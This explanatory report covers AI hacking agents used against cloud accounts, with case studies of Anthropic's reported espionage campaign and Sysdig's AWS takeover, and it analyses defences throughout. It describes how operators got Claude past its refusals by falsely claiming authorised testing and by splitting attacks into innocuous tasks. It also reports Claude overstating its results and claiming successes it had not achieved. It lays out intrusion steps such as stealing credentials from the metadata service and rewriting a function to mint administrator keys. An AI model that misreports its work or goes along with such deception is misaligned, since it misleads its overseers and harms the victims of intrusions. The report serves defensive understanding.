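# AI hacking agents against cloud infrastructure, and the race between attack and defence

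## How cloud intrusions work and what an AI hacking agent is

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. An AI hacking agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop and uses software tools to break into computer systems. Attackers were using these agents in real intrusions by 2025, and security companies also build them to find weaknesses before intruders do. In attacks on cloud accounts, the agents mostly repeat what human intruders already did, but faster and with less human labour.

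### Accounts, identities and permissions

A cloud account is a customer's rented share of a provider's data centres. It holds virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which run on one physical computer), databases and file stores, along with a bill and rules about who may use what. The customer's staff never touch the hardware. They create a database or delete an entire network by sending the provider a request through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program asks another to do something. The buttons on the provider's website send the same requests.

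Cloud providers and their customers share the security work. AWS describes its own part as security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure that runs its services, and the customer's part as security "in" the cloud. The division depends on what the customer rents. Under AWS's *Shared responsibility* guidance, a customer with a virtual machine must update its operating system, maintain any software installed on it and configure its firewall. For managed storage, AWS handles all of that, and the customer manages the data, the encryption options and the permissions. The customer sets permissions in both cases because AWS doesn't know which of a company's programs should be able to read its payroll, so a mistake in the permissions can expose the payroll even if AWS does its whole job.

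On older office networks, intruders targeted machines because they held the data and controls. In a cloud account, nearly everything happens through API requests, which the provider grants or refuses after two checks. It first uses a credential (a password, key or token) to verify who is making the request. The identity and access management service (IAM) then checks whether that user or program has permission. An intruder with a powerful credential can therefore copy a database or switch off an alarm without logging in to a machine. Taking over a machine may gain the intruder little if it has no permissions attached. For this reason, the rest of the report emphasises identities.

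Many of these identities belong to programs. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can hold, and a service account is Google's term for an identity made for a program. A program on a virtual machine needs a credential to use its role, but anyone who can read the program's files could take a password stored there. Providers therefore run a metadata service, an internal address from which a running machine can request information about itself, including a short-lived credential for its role. The program then doesn't need a stored password, but anyone who can make the machine send that request can obtain the credential.

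The standard rule for granting permissions is least privilege, which means that each user or program gets only what its task needs. Companies often break this rule because a broad role is quicker to set up than a narrow one. An overbroad role is an example of a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system open even though its software has no flaw. Another example is a file store that anyone on the internet can read.

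A vulnerability, by contrast, is a flaw in the software, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses it. The vendor can remove a vulnerability with a patch, a software update that every customer then has to install. The time to exploit is the period from the disclosure or the patch to the first attacks, and customers who haven't installed the patch by then are exposed to those attacks. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the vendor knows of it or has a fix, so customers have no patch to install. A vendor can't patch a misconfiguration either, because the software is working as the customer configured it.

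### The stages of an intrusion

Marlow Parcels, an invented delivery firm, runs its tracking website on a virtual machine in one cloud account and keeps its customer database in a second account. A developer in a hurry gave the website's role the right to change permissions throughout the first account.

The intruder begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out what Marlow owns and which parts can be reached from the internet. The website's address, the software behind it and any code Marlow's developers have published all help. Marlow can do little about this stage except put fewer systems and less information within public reach.

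Initial access is the intruder's first foothold. One component of the tracking website has a known vulnerability, and Marlow has not installed the patch that the vendor released three weeks ago. The intruder uses the flaw to make the web server send requests, including one to the metadata service that returns the credential of the website's role. Either the patch or a stricter setting on the metadata service would have prevented this. If an employee had left a key in published code, the intruder could have used it to gain the same foothold without an exploit.

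From here on, the intruder needs no more software flaws. The next step is privilege escalation, which means gaining more permissions than the foothold gave. The developer's shortcut makes this easy because the intruder can use the role to grant itself administrator rights. Least privilege would have ended the intrusion here, because a tracking website only needs to read parcel records. The intruder then turns to lateral movement, which means going from one compromised account or machine to others. Marlow's second account accepts administrators from the first to save staff a login, so the intruder can enter it too. Requiring a separate login would have hindered this move.

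The last step is exfiltration, which means copying data out of the victim's systems. A rule limiting where the customer database can be sent could still block the copy. An alarm could also help if a person or program responds before the copying finishes.

Real intrusions are less orderly. Each new credential gives intruders a new view of the account, so they return to reconnaissance repeatedly, and some skip a stage because the first key they find is already an administrator's. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues in *Can AI Attack the Cloud?* (April 2026) that breaking any one link in such a chain stalls the operation. At Marlow that is true only of links that every route shares. If Marlow patches the website, an intruder can still get in with a leaked key for the same role, but if it narrows the role's permissions, neither route leads further than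 the parcel records.

### The agent loop

A chatbot answers questions, whereas an agent, as Unit 42 describes it, receives an objective, plans how to reach it, acts through external tools, evaluates the result and repeats until it has met the objective. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent maintains state between turns, which in practice means keeping some record of what it has tried and found.

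The model in an AI hacking agent only produces text. Suppose an operator gives the agent a stolen Marlow credential and the goal of finding customer data. The model writes a plan and names a tool, such as a program that lists databases. Ordinary software around the model runs the program and adds the output to the text the model reads next. If the output is a list, the model picks the database most likely to hold customer data. If access is denied, the model may look for another identity with wider rights, and the process repeats.

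Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses "scaffolding" to mean the code, architecture and tooling around a model. It expects scaffolding to become the best sign of how dangerous an attacker is, because scaffolding lets an attacker chain the stages of an intrusion without human intervention between them. The individual techniques an attacker requests from a model will become a weaker sign as more people request them.

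Long before AI agents, hackers used automated tools such as vulnerability scanners, which crawl a website and flag whatever matches a known pattern. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, contrasts these scanners with an agent that can pick out the promising parts of an application, write its own test and interpret the outcome. The key difference is that an agent can adapt. It may find another way when it meets a refusal that would stop a script because the script's author did not foresee it.

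Agents also struggle with long attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, lists typical failures: running irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation, and failing to recover from simple errors without human help. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) likewise names planning errors and loss of context as the main weaknesses of offensive agents. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and it can miss an important line in hours of tool output.

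Multi-agent systems partly address this by dividing a task among several agents that share what they find. One might map Marlow's network, another probe the website, and a third use the stolen credential, while a supervising agent might assign the jobs and track the overall operation. Each specialist then reads only what is relevant to its own job, and the agents can work at the same time if the design allows it. By November 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

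### Attacks by agents and attacks on AI systems

"AI security" covers two different problems, threats to AI systems and the use of AI in attack and defence. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for agents, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly separates "cybersecurity for AI" from "AI for cybersecurity". Chu gives an example of an attack on an AI system, in which a company's agent retrieves a doctored document during a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and alters its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. A person could carry out this attack without using AI.

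The attacker controls the model behind a hacking agent, and the victim need not have any AI systems of its own, as Marlow does not. A separate literature covers attacks on a victim's own AI systems, which require different defences.

The two problems overlap in places. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) wrote in May that AI was both a tool for attackers and a valuable target. In LLMjacking, for example, an intruder uses a victim's cloud account to run AI models at the victim's expense. It still belongs with cloud intrusions because the intruder steals the use of the account, and the same controls on credentials and permissions apply.

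### A scale of autonomy

In reports of hacking, "autonomous" can describe anything from a model that explains error messages to one that runs an intrusion overnight. Autonomy here means how much of an operation runs without a person choosing or approving the next step. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) describes four levels of autonomy, which apply to hacking with little change.

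| Level | OECD term | The person's part | An attack on Marlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Human support | Takes every action and may ignore the advice | The model remarks that a role looks too broad, and a hacker tests the idea by hand |
| Approval | Human in the loop | Agrees to each action before the agent takes it | The agent prepares each step and waits for a yes |
| Supervision | Human on the loop | Watches, and can veto or stop the agent | The agent moves from stage to stage while a hacker looks on |
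| Full autonomy | Human out of the loop | None once the agent is running | The hacker sets a goal, leaves, and returns to a copy of the database |

The largest step on this scale is from a person approving each action to a person setting limits in advance and supervising what the agent does within them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which has a five-level version of the scale, calls this the critical distinction. The step also lets an attacker run more intrusions at once, because a person who has to approve every action can attend to only a few.

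In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which applies the OECD's levels to AI incidents, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. Marlow's security staff therefore don't make the attack less autonomous by cutting the agent off. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) rates the authority a system exercised during the incident, not the maximum its maker advertises. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) ties autonomy to what a system does without a new human decision, however many agents collaborate in it. Autonomy is also separate from skill, so a clumsy agent that nobody watches is still fully autonomous.

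The sources disagree about mixed cases. Suppose an agent breaks into Marlow alone but waits for permission before it copies the database. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* would rate the agent near the top, based on the strongest thing it did on its own. Mayoral-Vilches argues that an agent is not fully autonomous if a person can veto its work at any point, even in a later review. His example is XBOW, a system for testing companies' defences that its makers advertised as needing "no human input". Their own security team reviewed its findings before sending them to HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of vulnerabilities. Both readings have merit, so it makes sense to rate each stage separately. XBOW could search for flaws with little human help, but needed approval to submit a report.

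Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* credits AI with 80–90% of the tactical work in the operation the company disclosed in November 2025, and contrasts it with a June 2025 case in which humans still directed operations. The percentage measures how much of the work AI did, not who made the decisions, since a person who does a tenth of the work may still choose every target.

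Among research prototypes, offence is well ahead of defence on this measure. *A Survey on Agentic Security* placed 39 of 47 offensive systems at its Level 3, where systems largely run without human approval. Most of the 35 defensive systems sat lower because they had human checkpoints and limited authority to act. Part of the reason is probably that a defender's agent can shut down its own company's website by mistake, while an attacker's agent that errs usually just wastes one attempt. The prototypes show what researchers chose to build, though, and many would fail against a well-run account.

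### Why clouds suit agents

Unit 42 gives four reasons why cloud accounts are especially exposed to autonomous agents. The first is that every action in a cloud account can be taken through an API, and a language model handles an API's structured text far more reliably than a screen of windows and menus.

Secondly, an agent can query the environment. If it holds a credential with the right permissions, it can use the metadata service, lists of resources and IAM to find out what exists and which identities can do what.

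The third reason is complexity. A large company may have thousands of roles, many of them created for reasons nobody remembers, and mistakes go unnoticed because nobody reads the whole list. An agent can go through it systematically, and Unit 42 expects it to find some paths that human reviewers miss. Two settings that each look harmless, such as Marlow's overbroad role and its shared administrators, can together give an attacker a way in.

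A valid credential makes an intruder look legitimate. A request made with a website's credential looks like it came from the website, and the intruder doesn't need to install malware that a scanner could find.

Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security. It argued these points rather than measuring them, though it supported them with a test against a deliberately misconfigured Google Cloud environment. The first three would also help a defender's agent, which has the added advantage of permission to read everything from the start. Unit 42 urges defenders to adopt the same methods.

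The fourth favours the attacker more clearly, but an intruder with a genuine credential can still behave strangely. If a tracking website has read parcel records for two years and one night starts listing every role in the account, defenders can notice the intruder, provided they have kept the logs and look at them. Unit 42 reports that agents leave a different trail from human intruders, and that detection systems tuned to human habits struggle to recognise it.

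## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run software. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had built a multi-agent system around Claude Code and used it to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. Almost everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and several security researchers complained that they could not check its account.

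### The extortion case before it

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher. Claude searched the internet for vulnerable remote-access systems, collected credentials inside the victims' networks and copied their files. It then read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted a ransom note for each victim.

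Security researchers call this use of coding agents "vibe hacking". The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that listed preferred methods and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. The Chinese group made a similar false claim to Claude.

### Targets, results and attribution

The group, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and says technology companies and government agencies were among the victims, but does not name them.

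Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified about the campaign before Congress on 17 December 2025. He described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Another witness and a congressman at the same hearing spoke of attacks on organisations in the United States. The targets' names are not public, so nobody outside the investigation can confirm whether any were in the United States.

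Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited the network the attackers used to hide their traffic, a list of targets that matched known Chinese interests, and the operators' breaks for lunch and Chinese national holidays. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. He said he could not disclose all the evidence.

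Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that the choice of tool puzzled her, because a Chinese state group could run a private model and an American company was likely to catch the group. She suggested that the group wanted publicity in order to send a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that the group used an American model because American models were the best available.

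### How people and agents divided the work

People built the framework, the software that ran the agents. Klein called this the hardest part of the system. The framework connected Claude to ordinary, mostly open-source security tools and tracked each operation. An operator entered a target and started the framework, which split the attack into small tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked harmless alone, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. Graham told Congress that the campaign used no fundamentally new attack techniques.

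The table lists each stage with a control that could have hindered it. These are general controls for each stage, since Anthropic doesn't say which defences the victims lacked.

| Stage | What the agents did | What people decided | A control that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued systems and looked for weaknesses, on several targets at once | Which organisations to target | Fewer systems within public reach |
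| Initial access | Found a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested it | Whether to go ahead with the exploit | Fixing the flaw |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and tried them on internal systems | Whether to use the credentials, especially on sensitive systems | Least privilege and separate logins |
| Exfiltration | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | What to take and keep | Limits and alarms on outgoing data |

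Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per target. In one example from its full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator's review took five to twenty minutes.

The operator's approvals also came late. In the first example, Claude had confirmed that its exploit worked before the operator approved the attack. In the second, it had created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the data before the operator approved the final selection. The operator could still stop the operation then, but much of the harm to the victim had already happened.

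The agents needed human approval to move between some stages of an operation, but ran with little or no supervision within them. Claude kept detailed notes of what it had found and taken, so an operation could resume after a break or pass to another operator. Anthropic has evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### What the 80–90% measures

Tactical work here means tasks such as scanning networks, testing credentials and extracting data. Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80–90% of this work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It did not publish a list of the tasks or a rule for counting them. Its descriptions of the figure also vary, with the shorter summary applying it to the whole campaign and Graham's written testimony applying it to "campaign tasks".

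Measuring the work by time doesn't reproduce the figure. If the short times in each worked example are paired with each other, and the long times with each other, the operator accounts for only 3–5% of the hours. Including the time spent building the framework would raise the human share. That labour is a large part of the total effort if the attackers target one organisation, but a much smaller part if they target thirty.

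Anthropic's summary first said that the AI made "thousands of requests per second". The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person to have chosen each step, but conventional scanners are also fast, so the pace alone doesn't show that Claude was doing the analysis. A better sign is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic interprets as evidence that it was working through stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

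None of this measures judgement, so the figure can't be compared with other claims of autonomy. Anthropic's own descriptions of Claude's autonomy in the extortion case, for example, differed between August and November. In August the company wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to steal. Klein said then that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By November the company was saying that humans "remained very much in the loop" in the same case.

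Both descriptions could be accurate, but a single percentage would not show how the two cases differ. The criminal may have worked alongside Claude throughout and still let it make many of the decisions. The spies left Claude alone for hours but made the main decisions themselves.

Klein and Graham also estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people, though Graham called the estimate preliminary. This is probably the more useful number for defenders, because it bears on how many organisations a group of a given size can attack.

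### Invented findings

Claude often overstated its results to its operators. It reported credentials that didn't work, presented publicly available information as an important discovery and, according to Graham, sometimes claimed to have succeeded when it had failed.

The operators therefore had to check every result, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The time this took probably varied with the type of error, since a false password fails at the first login, but someone has to read a supposedly secret document to learn that it is worthless. Anthropic gives no error rate or estimate of the time lost. Its worked examples include a few minutes of human review, which suggests either that checking was usually quick or that the examples come from operations that went well.

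### The dispute over the evidence

Security companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can then search their own records for these traces. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that Anthropic's report included none, so defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims.

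Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that Anthropic's report contained nothing they could act on and that existing defences already detected the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar complaints. The pseudonymous offensive security specialist djnn objected that the report didn't identify the tools or the stolen information, and that outsiders could verify little of it. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one published in October by the security firm Volexity, which gave indicators of compromise for a different group that Volexity believed was using language models.

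Others doubted the central claim. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do so much when the models turn down other people's requests, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", as quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

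Anthropic had something to gain. Its report recommends AI for cyber defence, which the company sells, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Meta had its own interest in keeping open models legal. These motives are a reason to want better evidence, but they don't show that either side was wrong.

Klein replied to the complaint about indicators that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Private sharing helps the recipients protect themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check the story. Graham testified under oath, which makes a false statement riskier, but his testimony was still the company's own account.

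Anthropic agrees with Beaumont that the methods were old, but its main claim is that they required less human labour than before. The attackers' false cover story and their division of the attack into innocent-looking tasks partly address Tentler's doubt.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised an objection that is harder to answer. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools would have handled just as well. Anthropic also does not explain how it confirmed the successful intrusions. It could see only the group's use of Claude, and Claude's reports of its own success were unreliable, so records from the victims would be much stronger evidence.

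Anthropic later addressed some of the criticism. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, included indicators of compromise, and Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded it. The company also wrote that the method it had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. The newer cases make the original account more plausible, although Anthropic reported them too.

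### How much of it happened in the cloud

The November report doesn't say whether any of the victims' systems ran on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure, but it contains a few hints that some did. In the first worked example, Claude found the same kind of flaw as in Marlow's tracking website. Once inside, it discovered "metadata endpoints", a term that often refers to a cloud provider's metadata service. Elsewhere, Claude tried stolen credentials on container registries, which store packaged software and are common in cloud accounts.

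A company can also run container registries on its own hardware, and Anthropic's report doesn't say that Claude obtained a credential from a metadata endpoint, changed cloud permissions or moved between cloud accounts. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out long stretches of an intrusion, but weak evidence of how well they do against a cloud provider's identity controls. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) treated the cloud as a future concern when it invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify, writing that similar techniques "could be directed at" large cloud environments.

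## The takeover of an AWS account in eight minutes

On 28 November 2025, an intruder found a working AWS key in public storage and gained administrator rights over its owner's account about eight minutes later. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed the attack for Sysdig, a cloud security company, in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. They argue that the intruder probably used language models throughout. They knew what had happened in the account but had to infer the use of AI from traces, whereas Anthropic, in the espionage case, could watch its model at work but saw little of the victims' systems.

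Brucato and Clark's timeline comes from CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs API requests, so it is firmer evidence than a model's own reports of success. They don't name the victim or publish the logs, but they do list 18 network addresses as indicators of compromise.

### From a leaked key to administrator rights

The intruder took the key from S3 buckets (AWS's file stores) that anyone on the internet could read. The buckets held documents for the victim's AI models to look up. Their names followed the conventions of common AI tools, and the intruder was searching for such names. Other companies run a similar risk. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the security firm Tenable found in 2025 that 14% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, had at least one store of AI training data without an explicit block on public access.

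Closing the buckets to the public would have prevented this attack. Short-lived credentials might have prevented it too. The key had no expiry date, so it worked for anyone who found it until someone cancelled it. Brucato and Clark recommend using roles instead, whose temporary credentials may have expired by the time a stranger finds them.

The key belonged to a user that the victim had probably created to automate AI tasks. The user was not an administrator but could read settings across much of the account. The intruder used it to list databases, stored secrets, file stores, virtual machines, encryption keys and AI services. The researchers advise defenders to watch for sudden bursts of listing like this. An alarm at this point would have left the defenders only a few minutes to act.

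Six minutes in, the intruder began guessing the names of administrator roles. It failed to obtain "admin" and "Administrator" but, according to the researchers' timeline and table of attempts, obtained "sysadmin", "netadmin" and "account". A passage in their text lists "sysadmin" and "netadmin" as failures, but the timeline is more likely to be right because it follows the logs and matches the table. Every role has a list of who may use it, and shorter lists would have kept the intruder out of the three roles it obtained. Those roles probably lacked full administrator rights, because the intruder kept looking for a way to gain more access.

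It found one in a serverless function, a small program that the provider runs on request, on machines the customer doesn't manage. Such a function has its own role, as Marlow's tracking website did. The stolen user could change the code of functions, and one existing function had a role with administrator rights. The intruder replaced that function's code with code that issued a new key for one of the account's administrators. It needed three versions of this code. The first targeted a user called "adminGH", who had no administrator rights, and a later one reached a user who did. Eleven minutes after the key was stolen, the intruder had created an administrator of its own.

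Least privilege could have stopped the attack at two points. The automation user did not need permission to rewrite this function, and the function almost certainly did not need administrator rights. Narrowing the function's role is the more reliable fix, as it was at Marlow, because it works whichever key the intruder has stolen.

AWS told Hackread, for its article *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, that the incident did not affect its services and infrastructure, which "operated as designed". It attributed the compromise to misconfigured S3 buckets. The researchers' account is consistent with this, since the intruder used the customer's settings rather than a flaw in AWS's software.

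AWS sometimes catches a customer's mistake, though. In 2023, for *CloudKeys in the Air*, Unit 42 researchers deliberately leaked AWS keys on GitHub, a site where developers share code. GitHub spotted the keys and alerted AWS, which restricted them within two minutes. Brucato and Clark don't mention AWS restricting the key in the S3 buckets.

### Nineteen identities

The intruder used 19 identities during the attack, counting five users and 14 sessions, with a new session each time it took on a role. It took on some roles more than once, so the sessions involved only six roles, which makes 11 distinct users and roles. Four of the users already existed, and the intruder took them over by making new keys for them. The fifth was the administrator it had created.

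Spreading out like this made the intruder harder to follow and remove. If the victim had cancelled the original key after 15 minutes, the intruder could have carried on with another. The intruder also disguised where its requests came from. But new keys and new administrators are fairly rare in most accounts, so an alert on either would have given the victim a clear warning.

The account was one of several in the victim's organisation, and the intruder tried to reach the others. It tried to assume a role that AWS creates by default in an organisation's member accounts. It also tried this in the management account, which governs the others and doesn't have that role. Brucato and Clark describe no successful move into another account. Failing to enter the management account limited what the intruder could do next, because rules set there can bind even a member account's administrator.

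### Stolen data, stolen models and a rented machine

With its new administrator access, the intruder collected stored secrets, logs, the source code of functions and internal files from S3. The researchers don't say how much it took. It also read the findings of an AWS tool that warns customers about overbroad access, which gave it a list of further weaknesses to try. Few controls inside the account would have stopped an administrator. Keeping the most sensitive data in a separate account would have protected it better, provided that account did not grant access to identities from the compromised one.

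Forty-seven minutes after creating its administrator, the intruder turned to LLMjacking, the use of AI models at a victim's expense, which Sysdig first identified in May 2024. The intruder first checked whether the victim logged the prompts sent to the models, and found that it did not. Attackers had made the same check in earlier cases. Over the next 53 minutes, the intruder made 13 calls to nine models, including DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and four versions of Claude. Thirteen requests would normally cost very little, so the intruder seems to have been testing what worked rather than putting the models to use.

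A file that the intruder stored in one of the victim's buckets described a function with a public web address that would give Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited. The intruder could have shared or sold that address, but it lost access before setting up the function.

The intruder also tried five times to rent a virtual machine with some of AWS's most powerful AI chips, but failed each time because AWS had none available. The intruder then rented a smaller machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips. A script in the victim's storage would have prepared such a machine to train an AI model and opened a way into it that didn't require AWS credentials. The intruder may have wanted to train a model or resell the computing power, but shut the machine down after five minutes for unknown reasons.

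Brucato and Clark put the price of the machine at $32.77 an hour, or roughly $23,600 a month, which was the launch price Millman reported in *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning*. AWS cut that price by 33% from 1 June, nearly six months before the attack, according to its *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025). Holori's *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price* listed $21.96 an hour in July 2026, about $16,000 a month, for one of AWS's main American regions. Five minutes would cost less than $3 at either price, so the monthly figure is a cost the victim avoided.

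Organisation-wide rules could have blocked all three of these moves. One rule allows only approved models, whatever permissions the caller has, another allows only approved types of machine, and a third forbids functions with open public addresses. AWS recommends the third rule in *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, because a different group of intruders had created such a function earlier that month.

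The attack ended after an hour and 51 minutes, when the intruder lost access. Brucato and Clark don't say who cut the intruder off or what alerted them.

### The traces of AI

None of the logs directly showed the attacker using a language model. The evidence for AI use is a set of traces, and each one supports that conclusion only to the extent that a model was more likely than a person to leave it.

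The program that took over the function had explanatory comments and thorough error handling, as code from language models tends to, but careful programmers also write this way. The comments were in Serbian, which Brucato and Clark read as a hint about the intruder's origin. The language doesn't help determine whether a person or a model wrote the code, because models can write comments in Serbian when a user prefers it.

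The researchers also cite how quickly the program appeared as evidence of AI, and Hackread suggested that a person might not have been able to type it so fast. But this route to administrator rights was already publicly known, so the intruder could have arrived with a program that needed only a name filled in. The change of target after "adminGH" shows that someone or something was reading the results and reacting within minutes, but a person could have done that by changing one word.

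While trying to enter other accounts, the intruder used three account numbers that did not belong to the victim's organisation. Two were 123456789012 and 210987654321, and the third may belong to a real outside account. Brucato and Clark think these were probably hallucinations, or details made up by a model. However, AWS's documentation uses 123456789012 in an example of this same operation, so a person could have copied the example and forgotten to replace the number. The third number could be left over from an earlier target. Still, the intruder seems to have already listed the organisation's real accounts, and a person choosing each attempt by hand would be unlikely to try an obvious placeholder. The numbers therefore suggest automation, but they could have come from an unchecked script as easily as from an AI agent.

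The script for the training machine tried to download code from a repository, or shared code folder, under Anthropic's name on GitHub, but no such repository exists. This is probably the best single sign that a model wrote some of the attacker's code, because models often produce plausible names for things that don't exist, while a person who wanted to train a model would normally know where the training code was. The main alternative explanation is that the script was an unfinished template. It was written to carry on if the download failed, as a cautious programmer might do if the address still had to be filled in.

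One of the 14 sessions was named "claude-session". This is weak evidence of which tool the intruder was using, because whoever starts a session can call it anything, and the intruder's other choices included "test", "explore" and "pwned". An agent built on Claude might well use its own name, but the name may instead describe what the intruder wanted. The intruder was also trying to get access to Claude through the victim's account, and its files referred to a bucket called "anthropic-staging" and a planned user called "claude-bedrock-access".

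The price of the machine is another possible trace, though Brucato and Clark don't treat it as one. The intruder's script listed $32.77 an hour, months after AWS had lowered the price. A model could easily repeat an old price from its training data, but a person reusing an old script could make the same mistake, and the researchers themselves gave the same figure in February 2026.

An AI model is the simplest explanation for all the traces, and it probably wrote at least some of the scripts. The traces are not independent, though, because a person who stitched together old templates and examples from documentation could have left most of them. They are also better evidence of who wrote the files than of who ran the attack. Brucato and Clark suggest that the intruder used models to "make real-time decisions". This is the weakest part of their case, because a hacker who asked a chatbot for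 a script and ran it by hand would leave much the same invented repository as an unsupervised agent.

The pace of the attack doesn't establish how autonomous it was either. The timeline lists nothing between the eleventh minute, when the intruder created its administrator, and the fifty-eighth. An agent acting alone would have had little reason to wait, so a person may have been deciding what to do next, although the timeline may omit minor steps. The attack could fall anywhere on the scale of autonomy from advice upwards. Only the intruder's files, or the records of whichever company ran the model, could narrow that down.

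Some retellings leave out this uncertainty. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident list, states as fact that the attackers used language models and calls the AI's role "central".

### How fast scripts already were

Eight minutes was not unusually fast for a cloud attack. Sysdig (2023) had already found that attacks took an average of 10 minutes from reconnaissance to completion, based partly on decoy systems it ran between October 2022 and June 2023. Clark, who co-wrote the later report, said at the time that attackers could script their reconnaissance.

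Accounts of that research differ on what the 10 minutes cover. Computing's *Cloud attacks start within 10 minutes of credential theft* described them as the time before a targeted attack began. The Cloud Security Alliance said that the attack began after five minutes and that the intruder took five more to reach a goal such as privilege escalation.

Two scripted campaigns that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency give more precise comparisons. Unit 42 found that one group picked up leaked keys within five minutes and then made more than 400 API requests in seven minutes. AWS described a second campaign, which began on 2 November 2025, in which the attackers had mining software running within 10 minutes of gaining access.

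| Attack | What the first key allowed | Speed | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's decoy accounts, 2023 | Deliberately broad permissions | More than 400 requests in 7 minutes | None reported |
| Mining campaign described by AWS, November 2025 | Close to administrator rights | Mining within 10 minutes | None reported |
| Intrusion described by Brucato and Clark, November 2025 | Wide reading rights and changes to functions | Administrator rights in about 8 minutes | Inferred from traces |

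The miners' keys already allowed what they wanted to do, so a script could repeat the same steps in every account. The intruder of 28 November started with fewer permissions and had to gain more in an account it had probably never seen, changing its target when the first choice failed. An agent should be better than a fixed script at adapting like this. A skilled person with good tools might also have taken over the account in eight minutes, and the 2023 research suggests that some intruders were already escalating their privileges at about that speed.

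Shane Barney, the chief information security officer at Keeper Security, told Hackread that AI "removes hesitation" but had not invented a new method of attack here. If he is right, AI may most help less skilled intruders, who would otherwise have to stop and look up what a function's role can do.

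## Palo Alto Networks' test of an autonomous attack on Google Cloud

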